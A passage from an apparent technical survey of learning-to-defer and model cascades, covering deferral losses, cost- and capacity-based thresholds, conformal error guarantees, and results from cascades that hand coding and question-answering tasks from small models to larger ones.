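Mozannar and colleagues couldn't establish whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is. The paper also gives losses that keep both guarantees for other costs, such as a fee for each deferral on top of the delegate's errors. Both guarantees concern unlimited data, and realizable consistency applies only when zero error is possible, which is rare in practice.

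#### Adding a fee for each deferral

The earlier losses work poorly with fees, even though the theory allows them. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this to a fixed fee c pushing the training targets closer together. On tasks where the delegate is always wrong, the ideal output for class k becomes (η(k) + c)/(1 + L·c), where L is the number of classes. With 100 classes, a fee of 0.1 and a true class that is certain, the network should output 0.10 for the true class and 0.009 for each of the others, instead of the 1 and 0 it would output without a fee. The true class still ranks first, but a network trained on limited data can easily get the ranking wrong when the values are this small. On CIFAR-100, the first model's accuracy fell as the fee rose, even on its training images.

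The remedy is to keep the fee out of the first model's training. Narasimhan and colleagues either train with no fee and add the fee to the threshold afterwards, or freeze the first model and train only the deferral output with the fee included. Adding the fee to the threshold lets an operator change it without retraining.

### Learned rules against a plain threshold

Mozannar and colleagues also compared seven methods on real data with human answers. The table gives the whole system's accuracy for five of them. "Two confidences" is the method of Raghu and colleagues. The last column gives results for the realizable-consistent loss, mixed with ordinary training of the first model.

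| Task | Plain threshold | Two confidences | Mozannar–Sontag loss | One-versus-all | Realizable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Photographs, noise level 80 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Photographs, noise level 95 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
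| Photographs, noise level 110 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Photographs, noise level 125 | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

The plain threshold had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks and was never more than 1.4 points below the best method. In Mozannar and colleagues' own results, it beat the two-confidence method on six of the nine, although they describe that method as better and recommend trying it first. Most of the differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. The noisy-photograph tasks had about 240 test images in each of five random splits, so one image changes a split's accuracy by about 0.4 points.

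Learned rules gained much more with simulated delegates. When the delegate was perfect on five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the others, the threshold reached 74.7% and the realizable loss 79.5%. Real annotators' accuracy rarely varies this much between subjects, which probably explains the smaller gains with them.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, report a worse result for learned deferral. They compared two learned methods with thresholds on five uncertainty measures, using about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, 3% of which showed glaucoma. They tested whether balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, rose on the images the model did not defer.

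As the deferral rate increased, accuracy with both learned methods rose at first but then dropped, at a rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Each deferral rate needed a newly trained model, and small changes in the cost setting changed the rate greatly. One method mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Thresholds on the softmax probability and on two measures that account for uncertainty in the network's weights improved accuracy, as they should. A threshold based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, steadily reduced accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the images, only the two weight-based measures still worked properly, and one of them gave values so close together that setting a threshold would be impractical. On photographs from a different camera, no model classified well enough for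 deferral to matter.

The study is good evidence that these losses are hard to tune, but it doesn't test whether they serve their main purpose. It used no doctors' answers in training or evaluation. One loss treats the delegate as always right, and the other gives deferral the same weight on every image. Lemma 4.1 shows that, with a constant delegate, a threshold on the first model's true chance of being right is optimal, so a learned rule could at best have matched it. Wundram and Baumgartner also note that they tested only two learned methods on one dataset.

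### Several delegates

With several delegates, the optimal rule chooses the one with the lowest expected error plus fee. Suppose a junior reviewer errs on 12% of a certain kind of task and has a fee of 0.01, while a senior reviewer errs on 6% and has a fee of 0.09. The totals are 0.13 and 0.15, so the junior should get the task. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves that a surrogate loss with one output for each delegate can learn this rule, but cites earlier findings that such losses can underfit.

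One possible reason comes from the Mozannar–Sontag formula. If each of ten delegates has its own deferral output and is right 80% of the time, the weights add up to 9 instead of 1.8. In the three-class example, the outputs for classes 1 and 2 shrink from 0.33 and 0.17 to 0.07 and 0.03, so most of the training signal concerns the delegates and little of it helps the model tell the classes apart. Predicting each delegate's accuracy separately avoids this problem.

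Montreuil and colleagues also consider what information a delegate should receive, such as extra search results or a paid background check. The same source can correct one delegate's mistakes and add nothing to another's answer, so their system chooses a delegate and a source together. Multiplying a loss for the delegate by a loss for the source can lead the system to choose the wrong delegate. In their example, one delegate has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first delegate without advice. But the multiplied loss gives the first delegate a score of 0.60 and the second 0.40, where lower is better, so the system picks the second. The first delegate's score is worse because it counts an expensive source that the best choice doesn't use.

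Their own method estimates each option's failure rate separately for tasks where a fixed reference delegate succeeds and tasks where it fails. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference delegate fails on 20% of tasks, the option's overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. Because the reference delegate's result is known for every training task, tasks without the extra information still contribute to the estimate.

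### When combining answers beats choosing one

Every rule so far lets one party give the final answer, which can waste what the other knows. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an example with four equally common diagnoses. A vital sign and the patient's history, each with two possible values, together determine the diagnosis. The model sees only the vital sign and the doctor knows only the history, so each can narrow the diagnosis to two and guesses correctly half the time. No deferral rule based on the vital sign can do better. A system that combines the vital sign with the doctor's knowledge is always right.

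The limit of one half assumes that the doctor guesses at random. A doctor who always assumed a normal vital sign would be right whenever it was normal. The rule could then defer the patients with a normal vital sign and keep the rest, which would raise accuracy to 75%, still well below what combining the information would achieve.

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative *learning to ask*. A second model receives the original input and whatever the person adds, such as an answer, a test result or a written note. The optimal rule has the same form as before, with this second model in the delegate's place. The system asks when the expected reduction in loss exceeds a threshold, which is set by a limit on the number of questions.

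Hidden knowledge also limits deferral in less extreme cases. Suppose the model is right on 70% of a group of scans that all look alike to it. Extra information raises the doctor's accuracy to 95% for half of these patients, but the doctor is right on only 35% of the rest. The doctor's average is 65%, so the best rule based on the scan alone leaves every case to the model and scores 70%. Sending only the first half to the doctor would score 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral rule must be able to identify the tasks on which each party is better, and that training can't remove the loss when the difference depends on information the rule lacks.

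Combining a model's prediction with a person's can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model correctly puts the chance of one of two diagnoses at 80%, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time agrees. A standard formula for combining the two judgments gives 94%. But if the doctor looked at the same scan and noticed nothing more than the model did, the true chance is still 80%. In tests by Nalisnick and colleagues with people labelling distorted photographs, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined predictions. It did when a simulated person saw only the patient's details and the model saw only a picture of the skin. So combining is most promising when the person has information that the model lacks.

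### Matching the method to the data

The methods differ most in how much they need to know about the delegate.

| Method | Data for building the rule | Trains the first model? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | tasks with known answers and the first model's scores | no |
| Two confidences | the same, plus the delegate's answers on a sample | no |
| Rule fitted afterwards | both parties' answers on tasks that neither model trained on | no |
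| Joint training | true answers and the delegate's answers on the training tasks | yes |
| Learning to ask | true answers and the information the person would supply | usually, plus a second model |

The delegate's answer must be separate from the true answer, or the delegate will always appear right. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, three or more radiologists agree on the truth for each X-ray, and a different radiologist serves as the delegate. Joint training can work with fewer human answers than the table suggests. In the test with real people's labels of CIFAR-10 images, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 training images. They trained a model on those to predict when a person would be wrong and used its predictions for the other 50,000.

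The earlier pilot sample, with its results split by confidence, also gives a rough check of Lemma 4.1. If the delegate's advantage shrinks steadily as confidence rises, a threshold defers tasks in the right order. The next step is to split the low-confidence tasks by anything known in advance, such as topic or customer. In the tax specialist example, the advantage would be +35 points on tax questions and −20 on medical ones, so the operator could write a rule that defers only tax questions, without any training.

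A plain threshold is better when this check finds no such differences, when there are too few answers from the delegate to fit a rule reliably, or when the people or models acting as delegates change often. A rule fitted after the model is trained is worth trying when the delegate's strengths clearly vary but don't fit simple categories. Joint training requires the most data and control, and its largest measured gains were in experiments with simple first models, small training sets and simulated delegates with sharply defined strengths.

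## Setting the threshold

When a score ranks tasks well, an operator still has to choose a threshold. The operator can base it on the costs of errors and reviews, the number of tasks the delegate can take, or a target error rate.

### From costs

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the reviewer is wrong 4% of the time. If the model's answer is right with probability p, keeping it costs 100(1 − p) on average. Deferring costs 5 for the review plus 0.04 × 100 for the reviewer's own errors, or 9 in total. Deferral is cheaper when

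100(1 − p) > 9, which means p < 0.91.

The general formula is

threshold = 1 − reviewer's error rate − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

This is the optimal deferral rule for a delegate of constant accuracy. If an error costs only 20, the threshold falls to 0.71. The threshold never exceeds 0.96, however much an error costs, because above that confidence the model is more reliable than the reviewer.

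Whether a threshold of 0.91 divides the work depends on the tasks. The table gives the expected cost of 1,000 tasks, excluding the cost of running the model.

| Workload | Keep everything | Review everything | Threshold of 0.91 | Tasks reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 99% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Every task at 70% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 800 at 99%, 200 at 70% | 6,800 | 9,000 | 2,600 | 200 |

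The threshold beats both simple policies only in the mixed workload. If every task is at 99%, no score falls below the threshold, and if they are all at 70%, every score does, so the operator could drop the model.

The formula needs a calibrated score, meaning that the model is right on 91% of the tasks it scores at 0.91. An operator with enough labelled tasks can avoid this requirement by trying each threshold on a sample of them, adding up the cost of errors and reviews, and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. The reviewers' error rate must be measured on tasks near the threshold. If reviewers are wrong 4% of the time overall but 15% of the time on tasks that are difficult for the model, the threshold should be 0.80.

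### How the price of an error can rule out a cascade

The cost of an error is usually the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one, and they estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They take an average payout of $500,000 and assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so an error costs about $333. This estimate counts only malpractice payouts and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital should probably use a much higher figure.

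The choice between a cascade and sending every query to the large model can depend on how much an error costs. Suppose the small model costs $0.001 per query, the large one costs $0.01, and the cascade defers 30% of queries. The cascade then costs $0.004 per query, which is $0.006 less than the large model alone. If it makes one more error per 100 queries than the large model, it saves $0.60 per extra error, so the large model alone is better when an error costs more than $0.60. Raising the threshold reduces both the extra errors and the saving. If the cascade makes no more errors than the large model, as in the earlier mixed workload, it is better regardless of what an error costs.

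Zellinger and Thomson tested this on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen3 235B as the large model. If delay cost nothing, using the large model alone generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. Because the large model is slow, this break-even error cost rose to $10 when each minute of waiting cost $0.50, and to $1,000 when each minute cost $10.

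The exception was the cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which was unusually good at judging its own answers. This cascade beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, including some with errors priced at $10,000. But Llama 3.1 405B also graded every answer in the experiment, which, as Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge, may have made its self-assessment look more accurate than it was. The test set had only 250 questions, so at $10,000 per error, one more wrong answer raises the average cost by $40 per question. Zellinger and Thomson recommend using the most powerful model for work where errors matter. This advice is based on 2025 models and prices, and an operator can check it by dividing the saving per query by the extra errors per query.

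### From capacity

If reviewers can take 10% of cases, the operator collects recent confidence scores, sorts them and sets the threshold at the tenth percentile. With 1,000 scores, 100 should fall below it. The operator doesn't need to know the correct answers, but the scores must have enough distinct values. The small Gemini model in Burleigh's test used only three, so no threshold could have deferred exactly 10% of its judgements.

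The threshold has to change when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. Suppose the model gets 98% of easy tasks and 38% of hard ones right, its confidence score separates the two kinds, and reviewers can take 100 of the 1,000 tasks that arrive each day. The operator sets the threshold when 100 tasks a day are hard, then either leaves it fixed or recalculates the percentile daily.

| Hard tasks per day | Fixed threshold: tasks deferred | Fixed threshold: errors among kept tasks | Daily percentile: tasks deferred | Daily percentile: errors among kept tasks |
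|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 100 | 2% |
| 200 | 200 | 2% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 100 | 2% |

If the number of hard tasks doubles, the fixed threshold keeps the error rate at 2%, but the reviewers' backlog grows by 100 tasks a day. The daily percentile avoids the backlog, but the model answers 100 hard tasks itself. If the hard tasks disappear, the percentile still sends 100 easy tasks to reviewers, who may be less accurate on them than the model. A sensible compromise is to send reviewers only tasks below the fixed threshold, starting with those the model is least confident about, until the reviewers have no more time.

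#### Including the queue in the threshold

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the best threshold when deferred tasks wait in a queue. They assume that reviewers are always right, which gives

threshold = 1 − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ cost of an error).

The marginal cost of deferring a task is the review fee plus the extra waiting it causes. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5, each waiting task costs 1 per round, and reviewers have an even chance of finishing one task in each round. If no more tasks arrive, adding a task to an empty queue adds an average waiting cost of 1, so the threshold is 0.94. Adding one to a queue of ten adds 21, so the threshold drops to 0.74. When the queue is full, the system can't defer anything.

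Saketos and colleagues also consider a system that starts without calibration data and learns the model's accuracy only from reviewed tasks. If a few lucky results make one confidence level look reliable, the system stops deferring tasks at that level and never gets the results that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore deliberately underestimates accuracy at each level until enough reviews come in. In a test on medical exam questions, including the queue in the decision made no difference when reviewers cleared every deferral before the next question, but it made a large difference when they were slower. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers several answerers, each with its own long-run capacity limit, and presents a method that learns their strengths as tasks arrive.

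### From a target error rate

Some operators have an error limit to meet, such as at most 2% errors among the answers the model keeps. If they choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit on a calibration sample, the sample's error rate at that threshold may be low partly by luck, in which case the system exceeds the limit in use.

#### A guarantee for the kept answers

The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv allows for luck. The operator chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing it, then follows these steps:

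1. Sort the m calibration answers by confidence and try a threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the answers kept, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the error rate b at which a sample of n answers would have k or fewer errors with probability δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. This is the solution of Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the remaining part of the list each time, for ⌈log₂ m⌉ tries in all.

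The operator uses the lowest threshold that passed. Dividing δ by the number of tries ensures that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 1,000 calibration answers and δ = 0.05 split equally across ten candidate thresholds, each threshold's error bound has at most a 0.005 chance of failing. If a threshold keeps 600 answers and 12 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 4%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the bound would be about 3.2%, so testing ten thresholds instead of one accounts for about 40% of the gap between the observed rate and the bound.

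The CIFAR-10 results in the first section came from this procedure, with about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried six target error rates from 1% to 6%, and the error rate on new images stayed below the target each time. On ImageNet, the procedure guaranteed an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

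#### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use a calibration sample to control the error rate without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The basic version controls it only on average over possible calibration samples and future tasks, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the standard formula for a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. The number of wrong answers kept, as a share of all tasks, is such a loss. With n calibration tasks and a target α, the operator takes the lowest threshold for which

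(wrong answers kept + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next task wrong. With 999 calibration tasks and a target of 2%, the system can keep 19 wrong answers, so the operator works down the list from the most confident answer and stops just before the twentieth error.

A threshold can be set to limit errors as a share of all tasks or as a share of the answers the model keeps. If the model keeps 40% of tasks, errors on 2% of all tasks amount to 5% of the answers it keeps. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give methods for both. They recommend the first measure when total errors must stay under a fixed limit and the second when each answer has to be low-risk.

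The simple formula doesn't work for the error rate among kept answers, which can rise when a higher threshold removes correct ones. Angelopoulos shows that the guarantee then weakens the more the threshold moves when one calibration example is removed. The threshold should move little if the score ranks tasks well, but small sampling variations can move it a long way if every task has an error rate close to the target.

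In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an exact case in which choosing the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable exceeds the target error rate. They propose a more complicated procedure that uses separate data for proposing candidate thresholds, certifying one as safe, and making the final choice. The final threshold can be only slightly more permissive than the certified one. Suppose the target is 5% and the certified threshold keeps half the tasks with a 3% error rate. With 1,000 tasks for the final choice, one of their formulas lets the final threshold keep only seven more of them.

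Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a simpler scan. It starts with a high threshold and tests whether an upper bound on the error rate is below the target. It then lowers the threshold until a test fails, and uses the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full δ, because the scan can only end on a threshold whose true error rate is above the target if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

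The scan must start with enough kept answers for the error bound to meet the target. Kotte requires at least 20, but the simplest bound in that paper adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of kept answers. At δ = 0.1 and n = 20, this adds 27 percentage points, so a scan with a 10% target fails at its first step even with no errors. Passing takes at least 150 kept answers. When answers are simply right or wrong, Geifman and El-Yaniv's exact bound is a much better choice because it needs only 22 error-free answers for the same target and δ.

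#### When the target is out of reach

If the model is wrong on a share μ of all tasks and the target is a lower rate α, it must decline at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. Kotte derives this by supposing that every declined answer would have been wrong, the best possible case. For a model with a 20% error rate and a 5% target, the minimum is 15.8%. Five language models that Kotte tested on NQ Open, a set of factual questions, had an average error rate of 80%, so they would have to decline at least 78% of questions to reach a 10% target.

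The difficulty distribution determines how close the operator can get to this minimum. In the earlier mixed workload, with 700 tasks at 98% and 300 at 38%, the model can keep about 74% of tasks at a 5% error rate. In the even workload, where every task is at 80%, only a threshold that declines every task can meet the target.

All these guarantees assume that future tasks resemble the calibration tasks. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Bai and Jin extend their method to cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The guarantees also cover only the answers the model keeps, so the delegate's errors are additional.

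### Refusing a task and deferring it

Some tasks are too hard for every available model. Sending them to the larger model wastes a call, so the system needs to be able to refuse to answer. In the example below, the penalty is 100 for an error, 20 for a refusal and 5 for a call to the larger model.

| Task | First model's chance | Larger model's chance | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring | Cost of refusing |
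|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | 98% | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Demanding | 60% | 95% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly hopeless | 10% | 30% | 90 | 75 | 20 |

The best choices are to answer the routine task, defer the demanding one and refuse the nearly hopeless one. If the larger model can also refuse, deferring the nearly hopeless task leads to a loss of 25. Refusing it at the start reduces that loss by 5 because it avoids the call to the larger model.

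*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) sets two confidence thresholds for every model except the last. A model answers if its confidence is above the higher threshold, defers to the next model if it is between the two, and refuses to answer if it is below the lower one. The last model has only a refusal threshold because there is no later model to defer to.

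They illustrate the saving with a large model that refuses 30% of queries. Suppose the small models identify a fifth of those refusals in advance, and the large model would also have refused 80% of the queries they refuse early. The system then refuses 7.5% of queries early, at about a tenth of the usual cost. Total cost falls by 6.75%, while the share of refused queries rises from 30% to 31.5%.

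Zellinger and colleagues compared this arrangement with cascades in which only the last model could refuse. Across six benchmarks, early refusal cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while refusals rose by 4.1%. A score combining all three improved by only 2.2% overall, and the change varied widely between pairs of models. On grade-school mathematics problems, early refusal improved the combined score by 12% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model deferred to the 405-billion-parameter one, but worsened it by 12% for a pair of Qwen models. The gains were largest when model calls were expensive and the penalty for refusing was low.

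Early refusal depends on the two models failing on the same tasks, and this overlap reduces the value of deferral. If the delegate is a person who does well on tasks the model fails, some of the most useful deferrals are on the tasks with the lowest confidence scores, and a refusal threshold would prevent them.

### Setting several thresholds together

In a cascade of three or more models, each threshold affects which tasks reach the later ones. Bouchard derives a condition for setting them within a fixed budget. At the best setting, unless a threshold defers everything or nothing,

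expected gain in accuracy ÷ expected further cost

must be the same at every threshold. Both quantities refer to tasks whose scores are right at the threshold, and the further cost includes any later models that the task may reach.

Suppose deferring a task at the first threshold raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points and costs 2 cents, while deferring one at the second raises it by 6 points and costs 3 cents. The ratios of gain to cost are 5 and 2 points for each cent. Deferring two fewer tasks at the second threshold saves 6 cents, which pays for three more deferrals at the first. The system loses an expected 0.12 right answers and gains 0.30 at the same total cost. The operator can keep shifting deferrals this way until the ratios are equal.

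The 0.91 threshold from the first example meets this condition. A review at that threshold costs 5 and raises a task's accuracy by 5 points, from 91% to 96%. That is one point per unit of cost, which is the break-even rate when an error costs 100. If every task gains equally from deferral at the same cost, this ratio is the same at every threshold, so moving the threshold can't improve it.

The condition also provides a practical way to search for thresholds. Bouchard estimates each ratio from calibration tasks with scores near the threshold, shifts deferrals towards the higher ratio, and accepts a change if accuracy rises or the same accuracy costs less. Average accuracy on test data was within 0.12 points of that from an exhaustive search. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee the best setting, so it makes sense to start the search from several points.

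Error guarantees are also harder to keep with several stages. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with probability 1 − α. If the set holds a single answer, the cascade accepts it; otherwise it defers. With K models, the worst-case guarantee falls to 1 − Kα, so for three models at α = 0.05 it is 85%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each model in a cascade that judges the quality of texts. Stricter targets sent more cases to the stronger models, but the strongest still handled fewer than 30% of cases in every three-model cascade.

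### How many calibration examples a threshold needs

The number of sample tasks needed depends on how the operator sets the threshold. To match the capacity for handling deferred tasks, the operator needs only the sample tasks' confidence scores. With 1,000 scores, a threshold meant to defer 10% of tasks will usually defer between 8% and 12%.

For a cost threshold, a few hundred labelled tasks may be enough, because a slightly wrong threshold makes little difference. Zellinger and Thomson used 250 questions, Zellinger and colleagues used about 300, and Bouchard used between 527 and 999.

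Guaranteeing an error rate requires the most data, and only the kept answers count toward the requirement. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a threshold fixed in advance must keep at least 59 calibration answers, all of them correct. For a limit of 1%, it must keep 299. If the operator instead searches 1,000 answers for a threshold using Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which tries ten candidates, the 1% limit requires 528. Any errors among the kept answers raise these numbers.

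Labels from the delegate can be expensive too. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) train a rule for choosing among several delegates. During training, they ask at most one delegate about each task. They matched the accuracy of the usual method with less than 40% as many delegate answers.

Searching over many thresholds makes overfitting more likely, because the best result on the calibration sample is partly luck. But the number of examples usually matters more than the number of thresholds. Angelopoulos gives a worst-case bound on how far the expected loss can exceed its target when the operator picks from an evenly spaced grid. With 1,000 examples, the excess is at most 6.7 points for 11 thresholds and 7.5 points for 101. With 10,000 examples and 101 thresholds, it is at most 2.5 points.

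Choosing the models as well as the thresholds gives the search far more combinations to choose from. When Bouchard allowed longer cascades, accuracy on the calibration data could only stay the same or rise, since the search could still choose a shorter one. On new data, accuracy usually fell slightly. An operator can detect this drop by choosing the settings on one half of the data and testing them on the other, then swapping the halves. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies a check of this kind to a three-stage cascade with 36 combinations of deferral rates. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes of answer, was at most 0.52 points lower than when the same data was used for both choosing and testing. For one type of hallucination, no deferral was chosen every time, so the search should include that option.

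## Results when a small model hands tasks to a larger one

Software repair suits a cascade because many bugs are routine and running a large model on every one is expensive. A November 2026 study, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The first model was GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters), and the delegate was GLM-4.7 (355 billion). Each issue has a difficulty rating based on how long an engineer who knows the code would need to fix it.

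| Rated difficulty | Tasks | GLM-4.7-Flash solves | GLM-4.7 solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| Medium: 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Hard: over 1 hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

The researchers ran 36 open-weight models. GLM-4.7-Flash solved about 43% of all tasks, while another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 61.2%. But the Qwen models took many more turns to finish, which made each first attempt more expensive.

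The researchers simulated the cascade from recorded runs on the 466 tasks for which both models had complete records. GLM-4.7-Flash tried each task first, under a time limit. If it ran out of time or its patch failed, GLM-4.7 started from scratch. The simulated router used the true difficulty ratings to send hard tasks straight to GLM-4.7 and treated the rest as the cascade did.

| Policy | GPU-hours | Saving | Tasks solved |
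|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 alone | 2,585 | – | 71.2% |
| Cascade, two-hour limit | 2,160 | 16.4% | 73.4% |
| Router with true ratings | 2,122 | 17.9% | 73.4% |

Most of the saving came from the easy tasks, where the cascade cut GPU-hours from 821 to 546, or 33.5%. Subtracting those figures from the totals gives a drop from 1,764 to 1,614 GPU-hours for the medium and hard tasks combined, or 8.5%.

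Trying the small model first wasted compute on the hard tasks. The router saved 38 GPU-hours more than the cascade by skipping that first attempt on 38 hard tasks, or about one GPU-hour per task. When the researchers made every routing decision wrong, so that only the hard tasks went to the small model first, the total rose by 38 to 2,623 GPU-hours. A workload made up entirely of such tasks would use more GPU-hours with the cascade than without it.

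A simple cascade nearly matches a router that knows the human difficulty ratings, which the researchers treat as an ideal difficulty router. But those ratings are only a rough guide to what the small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, can do. The router still sent it tasks that it failed, including more than a third of the easy tasks and nearly two thirds of the medium ones. A router that could predict which tasks the small model would solve would avoid those failed attempts.

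The cascade also saves less than its deferral rate suggests, because the deferred tasks took GLM-4.7 about 50 minutes each, compared with an average of 42 over all tasks. The reported costs and running times imply that GLM-4.7 ran on eight GPUs. If GLM-4.7-Flash ran on one, its average attempt cost about a sixth as much as GLM-4.7's, so by the earlier break-even rule the cascade would save money at any deferral rate below about 83%. It deferred a little over half the tasks, which would save more than a quarter of the cost of running GLM-4.7 on every task if deferred tasks cost the same as others.

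### How much the tests contributed

This cascade used a time limit in place of a confidence score, on the reasoning that a small model tends to finish the tasks it can solve and keep running on the others. But the saving was largest with a two-hour limit, which was already the maximum for any run in the study, so the cascade stopped no run early. Nearly all the sorting of tasks between the two models instead depended on whether the small model's patch passed the benchmark's own tests.

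Someone reporting a new bug has seldom written a full set of tests like these for the fix. With perfect tests, a cascade solves every task that either model solves, so it can't do worse than the large model alone. The 2.2-point improvement therefore shows the benefit of a second attempt when the system can recognize a correct answer. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once.

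A less reliable check could eliminate that margin. GLM-4.7-Flash solved roughly 44% of the 466 tasks, so about 29 points of the cascade's 73.4% came from tasks that it failed and GLM-4.7 then solved. Suppose a check accepts every correct patch and 20% of wrong ones, at the same rate whether or not GLM-4.7 can solve the task. The cascade then loses a fifth of those 29 points and solves about 67.5% of tasks, fewer than GLM-4.7 alone. It solves more than GLM-4.7 alone only if the check accepts fewer than about one in thirteen wrong patches.

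The tests also explain why the easy tasks produced the largest saving, even though their rated difficulty varied least. With perfect tests, the saving depends mainly on how often the small model succeeds. A system without tests would need a confidence score to separate the 62% of easy tasks that GLM-4.7-Flash solved from the 38% it didn't.

The cascade also makes users wait longer. GLM-4.7 alone took an average of 41.6 minutes per task, while the cascade took 65.5 minutes with a 30-minute limit on the first attempt and 84.5 minutes with the two-hour limit that saved the most. These waits are tolerable for a bug that an agent fixes overnight, but not for a programmer waiting at the screen. The GPU-hour figures are also simplified. The researchers calculated them as if each task had the GPUs to itself, but up to 30 tasks ran at once, so a busy server could save more or less than 16.4%.

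### Cascades that rely on confidence

Bouchard tested cascades that relied on confidence scores because they had no answer checker. The eight models ranged in price from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and most are now well behind the best available. The five benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA), obscure facts (SimpleQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

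Bouchard evaluated nine deferral scores. Five came directly from token probabilities, two were trained to predict whether the current model was right, and two were trained to predict how much the next model would improve on it. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard chose the best models and thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 50 random splits. The baseline was the best single model within the same budget.

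These are the results for one of the simplest scores, based on the average entropy of the tokens:

| Benchmark | Cheapest model's accuracy | Best model's accuracy | Gain from a two-model cascade | Further gain from allowing a third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.4% | 84.3% | 3.9 points | −0.05 points |
| TriviaQA | 57.9% | 83.0% | 5.7 points | +0.05 points |
| MATH | 14.5% | 81.8% | 2.8 points | −0.08 points |
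| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 38.2% | 8.2 points | −0.10 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9% | 70.0% | 7.0 points | −0.03 points |

Across all nine scores, the gain from a two-model cascade ranged from 2.1 to 8.2 points. No score was best on every benchmark. A rule that predicted the next model's improvement from the text of the question and answer had the largest gain on TriviaQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench, but the smallest on MMLU.

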